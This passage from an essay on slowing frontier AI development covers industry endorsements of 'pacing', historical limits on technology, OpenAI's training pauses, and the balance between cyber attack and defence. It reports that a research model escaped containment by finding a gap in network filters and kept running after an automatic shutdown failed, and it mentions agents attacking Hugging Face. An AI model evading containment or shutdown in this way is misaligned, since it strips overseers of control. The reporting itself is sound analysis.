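So even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to accept the 60-day rule, provided safety research is making reasonable progress. Amodei's decision to move staff from capabilities to safety matters because a delay achieves little if nobody does more safety work.

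### The staff letter and the September endorsements

The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026 and that now has 1,386 signatories. Its signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing.

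The request is modest, since a person could sign the letter without wanting anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in support that the benefits would be enormous and that people could have them if they built such tools before the tools were needed. Another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

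Amodei went further by asking companies to slow down now. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) recorded the responses that the heads of three rival laboratories posted on 12 September.

| Person | What he wrote | What he had said before |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, then founded an AI company |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction; proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, but opposed mandatory government approval in 2025 |
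| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details "need working through" | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction; proposed international oversight of AI |

Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That may be true of calls from inside the industry, but it leaves out the 2023 letter.

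Of the three, only Altman soon made a specific commitment. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but said OpenAI need not wait for Congress or for an exemption from antitrust law. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing in general terms, and none of the three said how much his company would slow down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the whole idea.

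### Slowing down in order to go faster

Someone who wants AI as soon as possible might also support pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao made this argument in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), published ten days after Amodei's essay. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", sums up his argument by adapting a soldiers' saying, which means that people who rush make mistakes and then lose more time than they saved.

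In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. American regulators halted several trials, and the field took years to recover. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't set, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders already wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI.

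If an accident would lead governments to ban advanced AI for ten years, a 126-day delay would be about 3.5% as long as the ban. Someone who cared only about speed should therefore accept the delay if it made the ban at least 3.5 percentage points less likely. Nobody knows whether a delay would reduce the risk that much. But the argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction, so it could persuade accelerationists who think Amodei's fears are absurd.

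They might still share Bostrom's worry that a short pause would become permanent. An agency that can extend a 60-day wait could keep extending it, and Amodei's outline gives it no obvious reason to stop.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get the rules written to suit themselves. He repeated the accusation after Amodei's second essay, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies wanted rules that would "cement their market position".

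Some people who want AI regulated are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that preserve the current ranking, and it can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a startup can.

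However, Sacks's dare is a poor test of motives. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so honest and scheming companies alike would ask for a law that binds everyone. A better test is whether the proposed rules would hurt the company proposing them.

Several of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. The 60-to-90-day wait would be hardest on whichever company had just built the strongest model, because it couldn't use that model to develop the next one while rivals a few months behind caught up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. The charge is stronger against the testing and auditing rules,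 which would make it more expensive for a newcomer to reach the frontier.

Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's dare by delaying a model for six weeks in a race where the leaders are a few months apart. But it adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60, and its share price rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement. The voluntary steps are some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they don't prove that it sacrificed much.

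A better objection concerns Amodei's record as a forecaster. In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), the writer Andrew Sharp recalls that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now looks harmless. He also considers the Hugging Face incident overblown. He calls the AI leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable" and says these leaders forget that people can intervene, for instance by restoring a bank's records from offline backups.

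GPT-2 is a good reason to discount Amodei's predictions. But his September warning about a botnet included a timeframe of six to twelve months, which makes it more specific than most, and the case for pacing doesn't depend on it. Sharp himself expects self-improving AI soon, if it doesn't already exist. His confidence that people can fix whatever goes wrong depends on their having time to do it, which pacing is meant to provide.

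### What the converts gave up and what they kept

Amodei gave up the belief that safety work could keep up with AI however fast AI advanced. He now wants capabilities to advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His position is close to Buterin's, but Buterin mostly wants to speed up defensive work, while Amodei also wants to slow AI development.

He kept most of the rest. He still believes that others will build advanced AI if democracies stop, and that delay costs lives, so he rejects a pause. He also kept a version of the argument for competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, he says, it attracts talented recruits, and other companies copy the practice to win them back. But he admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that the standards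 Anthropic sets are still far too low to justify speeding up its competitors.

Altman has changed his view of government's role the most. In 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get official approval before releasing models would be disastrous for America's lead. By December 2026 OpenAI's leaders were saying that laboratories should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Altman still fears concentrated power. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said in September that AI could go very badly in two ways, through concentrated power or loss of control. Verdon and Buterin also fear concentrated power, and this fear gives Altman a reason to prefer shared standards to a single authority.

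Hassabis changed his position least, since he already wanted international oversight. Musk's position is the hardest to determine. He signed the call for a pause in 2023 and then started a company to compete with the companies he wanted to pause, which is consistent with thinking that others will build AI anyway. If he now believes that all the developers can slow down together, he has abandoned that argument, but his comment "Dario is right" is too short to show whether he believes this.

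## Can the development of advanced AI be slowed?

If AI is inevitable, as some people say, every plan to slow it will fail. Their view combines three claims: that nobody can stop AI forever, that nobody can delay it by years, and that nobody's choices affect what kind of AI people build. Governments have had very mixed results when trying to hold back other technologies. In 2026, one leading AI company twice stopped some of its own work.

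### Five earlier attempts

Nuclear weapons, which Max More used in 2000 as proof that governments can't control a technology, have spread much less than President John F. Kennedy feared. In 1963 he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs. The other signatories promised not to build any and to admit inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, North Korea signed and then left, and South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining. The treaty did far less to restrain the countries that already had weapons. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

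The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

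Efforts to prevent human cloning have been more successful. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States never passed a federal ban, but there is also little demand, since a cloned baby offers parents and governments very little that they want.

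Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done this to twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a year later a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist has publicly repeated the experiment, though American startups have begun raising money for research in the field.

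The attempt to ban poison gas failed. At The Hague in 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other countries promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread it. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which allowed German officials to argue that they had kept their promise about shells. Britain was using gas by September. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people during the First World War.

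### What made restraint hold

Four features seem to explain most of the difference between these cases. The last row of the table gives the same features for frontier AI.

| Technology | Expensive? | Few suppliers? | Cheating easy to see? | Little to gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | For most countries | Most complied; the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
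| Poison gas (1899–1915) | No | No | Only in use | No | Failed in the first year of the war |
| Human cloning | No | No | No | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | No | No | No | So far | One scientist broke the rule and went to prison |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for whoever gets there first | Yes | For large data centres | No | – |

People leave even a cheap technology alone if they don't much want it, but restraint on technologies they do want has worked only where those were expensive and hard to hide. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but this pattern fits what the founders of Mechanize concede about cloning, and it makes nuclear weapons the closest match for AI.

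The parallel with nuclear restraint should worry supporters of a pause as well as encourage them. Nuclear restraint mostly kept new countries from acquiring weapons, while a pause in AI would have to restrain those already in the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their arsenals, but only after each had enough weapons to destroy the other. A country that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may not accept parity.

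Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, thinks a deal is also more attractive because AI could endanger the country that builds it, which nuclear weapons almost never do. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he said that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If American and Chinese leaders came to agree with him, each would have a selfish reason to slow down, though this argument won't persuade an optimist who puts the risk at 1%.

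### Chips and data centres

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The chips end up in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. This concentration makes AI development unusually easy to inspect, though China is working hard to build its own chip industry.

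Slowing AI may be difficult because training keeps getting cheaper, anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best American ones, and safety laws tend to exempt armed forces.

Cheap training and downloadable models undermine a limit on frontier AI less than they first appear to. DeepSeek's cheap model caught up with work that others had already done, but advancing the frontier still takes an enormous amount of computing power. Downloaded models can't be recalled, so any attempt to keep today's abilities away from criminals will fail, but having an existing model doesn't enable anyone to build the next generation.

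Military exemptions are a worse problem. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The Soviet weapons programme shows what a government can do when nobody may inspect its laboratories. An army could also rent space in an ordinary commercial data centre. A limit that exempted armies would restrict developers who had agreed to monitoring but not the military developers Buterin fears most.

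Inspectors also need a way to measure a model's intelligence, which is harder than counting warheads. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they could monitor AI better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of this score falls to about 0.68 to 0.7.

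Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies' scores aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 69. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens, its error per token is 0.69. If the second divides it into 150, its error per token is 0.46, so the second model looks much more advanced. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this. Developers would still have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen in training. One company might also be better at predicting text while another was better at using what it had learned.

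### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release, and the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring system would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for monitored work.

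OpenAI's pause was only partial, as it continued smaller training runs and evaluations but kept many jobs involving its upcoming model Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff must now pause a training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Rivals didn't join the pause. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than a month later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

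The second pause was broader. It followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

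OpenAI then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. By November the company could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

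These pauses show that a leading company can stop despite fierce competition, which disproves the crudest version of the claim that AI development is inevitable. OpenAI stopped without a law or agreement requiring it to, and it remained one of the leaders. But each pause lasted about two weeks, followed an embarrassing accident and ended when the company had fixed the fault. A pause to solve misalignment would have no such obvious end point. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its pause hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground.

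### How much of a lead a wait would use

That cost is easy to estimate for a country. Suppose the United States is six months, or 182 days, ahead of China, which is at the low end of both Sacks's and Amodei's estimates. American companies then stop all progress for 60 or 90 days, the range Amodei has suggested for his waiting period. If *w* is the length of the wait and *s* is the share of China's progress that comes from copying American work, the lead left at the end is

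182 − *w* × (1 − *s*)

| What China does | Lead left after a 60-day wait | Lead left after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed without copying (*s* = 0) | 122 days | 92 days |
| Continues, but gets half its progress from copying (*s* = 0.5) | 152 days | 137 days |
| Waits just as long when it reaches the same level | 182 days | 182 days |

In the worst case, each wait would use up a third to a half of the United States' lead over China, so three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would nearly eliminate it. If China waits too, the lead shrinks while American companies wait and grows back while China waits, so it ends up unchanged.

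The middle row may be the most realistic. Kokotajlo thinks "slowing the US slows China too", because Chinese companies build so much on American progress. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. China may also be less keen to race than Americans assume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026). But some Chinese companies do want to build it, and the government's aims can change.

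Amodei's rule is milder than a full stop. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would cause delays totaling 126 days. With a six-month lead, the United States would still reach the same point 56 days before China, even if China didn't wait or copy at all. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day rule would add about 189 days, and China would get there a week before the United States. So the United States could adopt the 60-day rule alone and stay ahead, but it would need China's agreement for anything much stricter.

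A leading company has less room to slow down on its own. Its closest American competitors may be only two or three months behind, so a single 90-day wait could lose it the lead. That is a good reason to want a rule that binds all the companies.

### What governments have done so far

Companies can't safely write that rule themselves. American antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to produce less as a crime, even if they have a good reason. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed pacing, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements of support are not a contract, and the suit may fail. But it gives every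 company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing specific limits with competitors. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

A law ordering companies to wait would avoid the problem, because they could obey it without reaching an agreement. Three major proposals were before Congress or in draft by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18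 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028, when AI will already have taken over AI research completely in Kokotajlo's median forecast.

The United States and China have discussed AI but have put very little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in any written statement from the talks.

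As the Hague declaration shows, governments may not keep a written promise, and they are even less likely to keep an unwritten one. The incident channel could still be useful, because if both governments hear about the same kinds of escapes and attacks, they may come to share Kokotajlo's view that their own AI endangers them. So far, neither government has agreed to let the other check anything.

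### The "Plan A" proposal

The most detailed plan for such checks is *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. It is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and other countries with major AI projects or chip factories join later. Each country controls its own companies, and the others verify that it is doing so, without a world regulator.

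Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in his 2026 interview with Rodriguez:

1. **Buy time.** AI research continues at an ordinary pace, and nobody lets AI improve itself at runaway speed.
2. **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their models, or "everything but the model weights", as he told Axios' *First look*.
3. **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up, so no small group has a monopoly.
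4. **Make it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres they built under it, so that a new race would start with no more computing power than the old one.

In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that inspectors checking compliance can fairly easily learn where chips are and whether they are switched on. He said it is harder to tell whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions, which needs more research, and harder still to do so without exposing trade or state secrets. His team now puts the initial cost of the equipment at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Nvidia earned more than $10 billion in a few weeks of 2026.

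Plan A has to cope with cheating. Suppose a secret project controlled all of the 1% of computing power outside declared data centres. Kokotajlo has said that companies' training computing grows about threefold a year, so the project would have roughly what the whole industry used four years earlier. It couldn't keep up with open projects that were still advancing, but it could use the methods they published. If the open projects' AI stopped improving entirely, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, the secret project would match it after about four years. Plan A includes a freeze in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform the top human experts. Inspections would have to be most effective during that freeze, and if it lasted long, inspectors would have to find more than 99% of the chips.

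The fourth principle looks weakest. A government would have to destroy some of its most valuable property just when it most wanted to use it, and its rival would have to believe beforehand that the government would do so.

Plan A allows more growth than techno-optimists would expect. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Accelerationists still criticised the plan, dismissing the premise that superintelligence would otherwise destroy humanity.

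Readers who accepted the premise had doubts about the politics. One complained on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, that the plan assumes "the US makes only good decisions", and asked who could make the deal, given that only someone like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. Another, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thought politicians would be more likely to nationalise the AI companies, an outcome the scenario leaves out. The AI Futures Project itself gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He and Buterin disagree about the danger at least as much as about the remedy, since Buterin puts the risk at 12% even without such a plan.

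### Whether enforcement needs a police state

Kurzweil wrote in 2004 that only a totalitarian system could stop these technologies, and Steve Hsu told Verdon that a limit on AI would require a world government. Whether they are right depends on what authorities would have to monitor to enforce a limit.

At present, inspectors would have to watch chip factories and large data centres, which are owned by a few very rich companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than a thousand nuclear sites with about 2,500 staff, and people in the countries it inspects hardly notice. Inspecting AI hardware would be more intrusive for the companies but not for their customers. Buterin's proposed emergency switch would likewise not affect laptops.

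A permanent ban on AI above today's level would one day have to cover computers in people's homes, and the police would need to know what every owner was running. Buterin estimates that laptops will match today's supercomputers in about five years. That is probably too optimistic, but the ban would face the same problem even if laptops take fifteen. Kurzweil's warning therefore applies to a ban that lasts for generations, but not to a pause of several years.

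Unrestricted AI development could also lead to authoritarianism. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. A company that could do this would have more power over its rivals than any inspector. OpenAI's leaders say they want something milder. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and an earlier OpenAI policy statement supports international work on "when and how development should slow or stop".

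### Which claims survive

The claim that nobody can stop AI forever is probably true. None of the five attempts made people permanently give up something cheap, easy to hide and enormously useful, and AI is likely to become all three.

People's choices affect what kind of AI they build. After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model responsible and planned a new run with more work on alignment. Another company might have patched the filter and kept the model. OpenAI's decision led to a different AI, though nobody knows yet whether it is safer.

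Advanced AI could be delayed by years. The hardware comes from a few suppliers, inspectors could find almost all of it, and a country with a six-month lead could begin with short pauses while it negotiated longer ones. Techno-optimists who want to rule out a long pause therefore can't claim that it is impossible, only that the American and Chinese governments won't agree to one in time. That forecast is reasonable, since even Plan A puts its own chances at 20% or less. But it can't justify opposing a deal in the way that impossibility would, because opposition itself makes a deal less likely.

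## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

If the American and Chinese governments can't agree to slow AI down, the defences Vitalik Buterin wants to build first will matter even more. But attackers will have AI too, so his programme works only if defenders can stay ahead of them. In 2000, Ray Kurzweil also expected defenders to stay ahead, and computer viruses were his main evidence.

### Kurzweil's computer viruses

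When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil pointed out that an "immune system" had developed in response. He put the damage from viruses at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers. In 2004 he attributed this success to the many responsible people who knew how viruses worked, and said that keeping this knowledge secret would have slowed those people down.

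Kurzweil's estimate still looks reasonable for viruses. NotPetya, the most destructive so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, or roughly 0.01% of world output that year. But his estimate is too low for computer crime as a whole. In 2020 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the security company McAfee put the yearly cost of cybercrime at about $945 billion, around 1% of world output. Even if computers were credited with all of that output, the cost would be ten times Kurzweil's limit, though hardly anyone would give up computers to avoid it.

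But a low average is weak evidence that catastrophes are unlikely. Nuclear weapons, for example, have killed nobody in war since 1945 but are still dangerous.

Kurzweil acknowledged that computer viruses don't kill people, but he thought this strengthened his case. He argued that, for that reason, people release them more readily and society is fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected a "vastly more intense" response to anything that could kill on a large scale.

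Covid tested that prediction. Companies had a vaccine ready within eleven months, far faster than ever before, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Vaccines take longer to deploy than software fixes, which can reach millions of computers in a day, because someone has to manufacture each dose and inject it. The effort against the pandemic also faded quickly, and Buterin complained in 2024 that governments were neglecting cheap precautions such as air filters.

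### What happens when both sides try harder

Some optimists doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defense much, because attackers and defenders have always adopted new technology together. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, relies partly on a graph of deaths in conflict over the centuries, which has no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a city, but countries are so afraid of retaliation that nobody has used one for eighty years.

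Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of software, attackers and defenders search the same system for flaws, and each side finds them at random. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. If the system has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, the number that attackers can use is on average

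*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws.

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.5 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools mostly help attackers. Once both sides find more than half, better tools leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border but a very large one can cover all of it.

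The last two rows suggest that who gets the better tools first matters more than hurrying through the dangerous middle stage, as an accelerationist could propose. Attackers can use nine times as many flaws when they are ahead as when defenders are ahead by the same amount.

Defenders of a large system also have to be extremely thorough. If it has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 95% of them, attackers will still have about 48 that defenders missed, and one may be enough. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. But companies are now using AI to write enormous amounts of new code, and the events of October 2026 showed how long a fix can take.

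### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Two flaws that had been in PHP for over a decade allowed a stranger to run code on other people's servers. Both involved computer memory. If a request failed at a particular moment, PHP could keep using incomplete or outdated data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of one flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
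| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit through an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI separately reports the same underlying fault |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak online |
| 21 October | PHP's developers publish the fixes |
| 19 November | The developers fix seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had not fully closed |

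AI sped up the search so much that Calif had a working attack within 12 days. The attack used a fault that PHP's developers had known about for two years, and the fix took another 71 days. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that the earlier delay was a "structural failure". Each possible fix would have caused other problems, and a small team that made decisions by consensus couldn't choose between them. AI has also given the team more to read. Since July, the team has worked through over 100 reports that were mistaken, repeated or impossible to reproduce, and a person still makes every decision.

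Calif and OpenAI found the same fault independently, which is partly good news. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that defenders benefit when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because defenders are then fixing the ones attackers would have used. But defenders benefit only once the flaw is fixed, and until then anyone with similar tools may find it too. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that the attempt Amazon recorded came four days before the fixes. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

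The known damage was small. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the fixes came out, but attempted attacks don't always succeed. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, noted that researchers watching the attacks had not established how many organisations had been successfully attacked. By 30 October there had been no wave of successful attacks, though many servers still lacked the fix. Whittaker, who had expected mass hacks, credited the developers for keeping the details quiet for so long, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

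By December, people were asking whether the response had been an overreaction, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because the precautions may have been the reason for it. The precautions were also disruptive. Many websites went offline until they could install the fix. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence blamed hurried patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November.

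*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That seems to be true, but OpenAI's restrictions on its models deserve some of the credit. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that OpenAI's programme gave PHP's defenders access to security models that the company keeps from the general public. If everyone had had those models in July, attackers could have begun searching on the same day as Calif. The best downloadable models are only months behind, so this kind of head start won't last long enough for a team that takes two years to choose a fix.

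Defenders' best long-term hope is to remove whole classes of flaw at once. Formal verification lets programmers prove that a program never misuses memory, which would rule out errors like the two in PHP. This used to be too laborious for most software, but AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, formal verification reduces *N* instead of increasing *D*. However, somebody has to pay to rewrite the old software. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation has about as many contributors as before, while bug reports keep rising.

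### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is harder to repair than an ordinary program. It protects messages and proves identities using mathematical problems that are supposed to take too long for anyone to solve. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography.

The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their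 models from helping people develop new attacks.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are while the details remain secret. Past cases suggest that replacing a weak method takes many years. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a widely used way of giving files a digital fingerprint, was weaker than its designers had intended. In 2017 another team produced two different files with the same fingerprint, and some systems still use SHA-1 today. Defenders had twelve years' warning, but AI could make the next warning much shorter. Replacing a broken code also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

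Buterin's plans are especially exposed to this danger. His emergency switch for AI hardware relies on digital signatures, so anyone who could forge them could keep their own machines running through a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose such findings carefully but not to slow down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Kurzweil made much the same case for studying viruses openly. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses and prepare replacements, but it doesn't require publishing a method of attack before the replacements exist.

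### A trial with 153 beginners

Biology has no equivalent of the PHP timeline, because nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with AI's help. The best evidence about would-be attackers comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models without their usual safety filters; the rest had only the internet. They all worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

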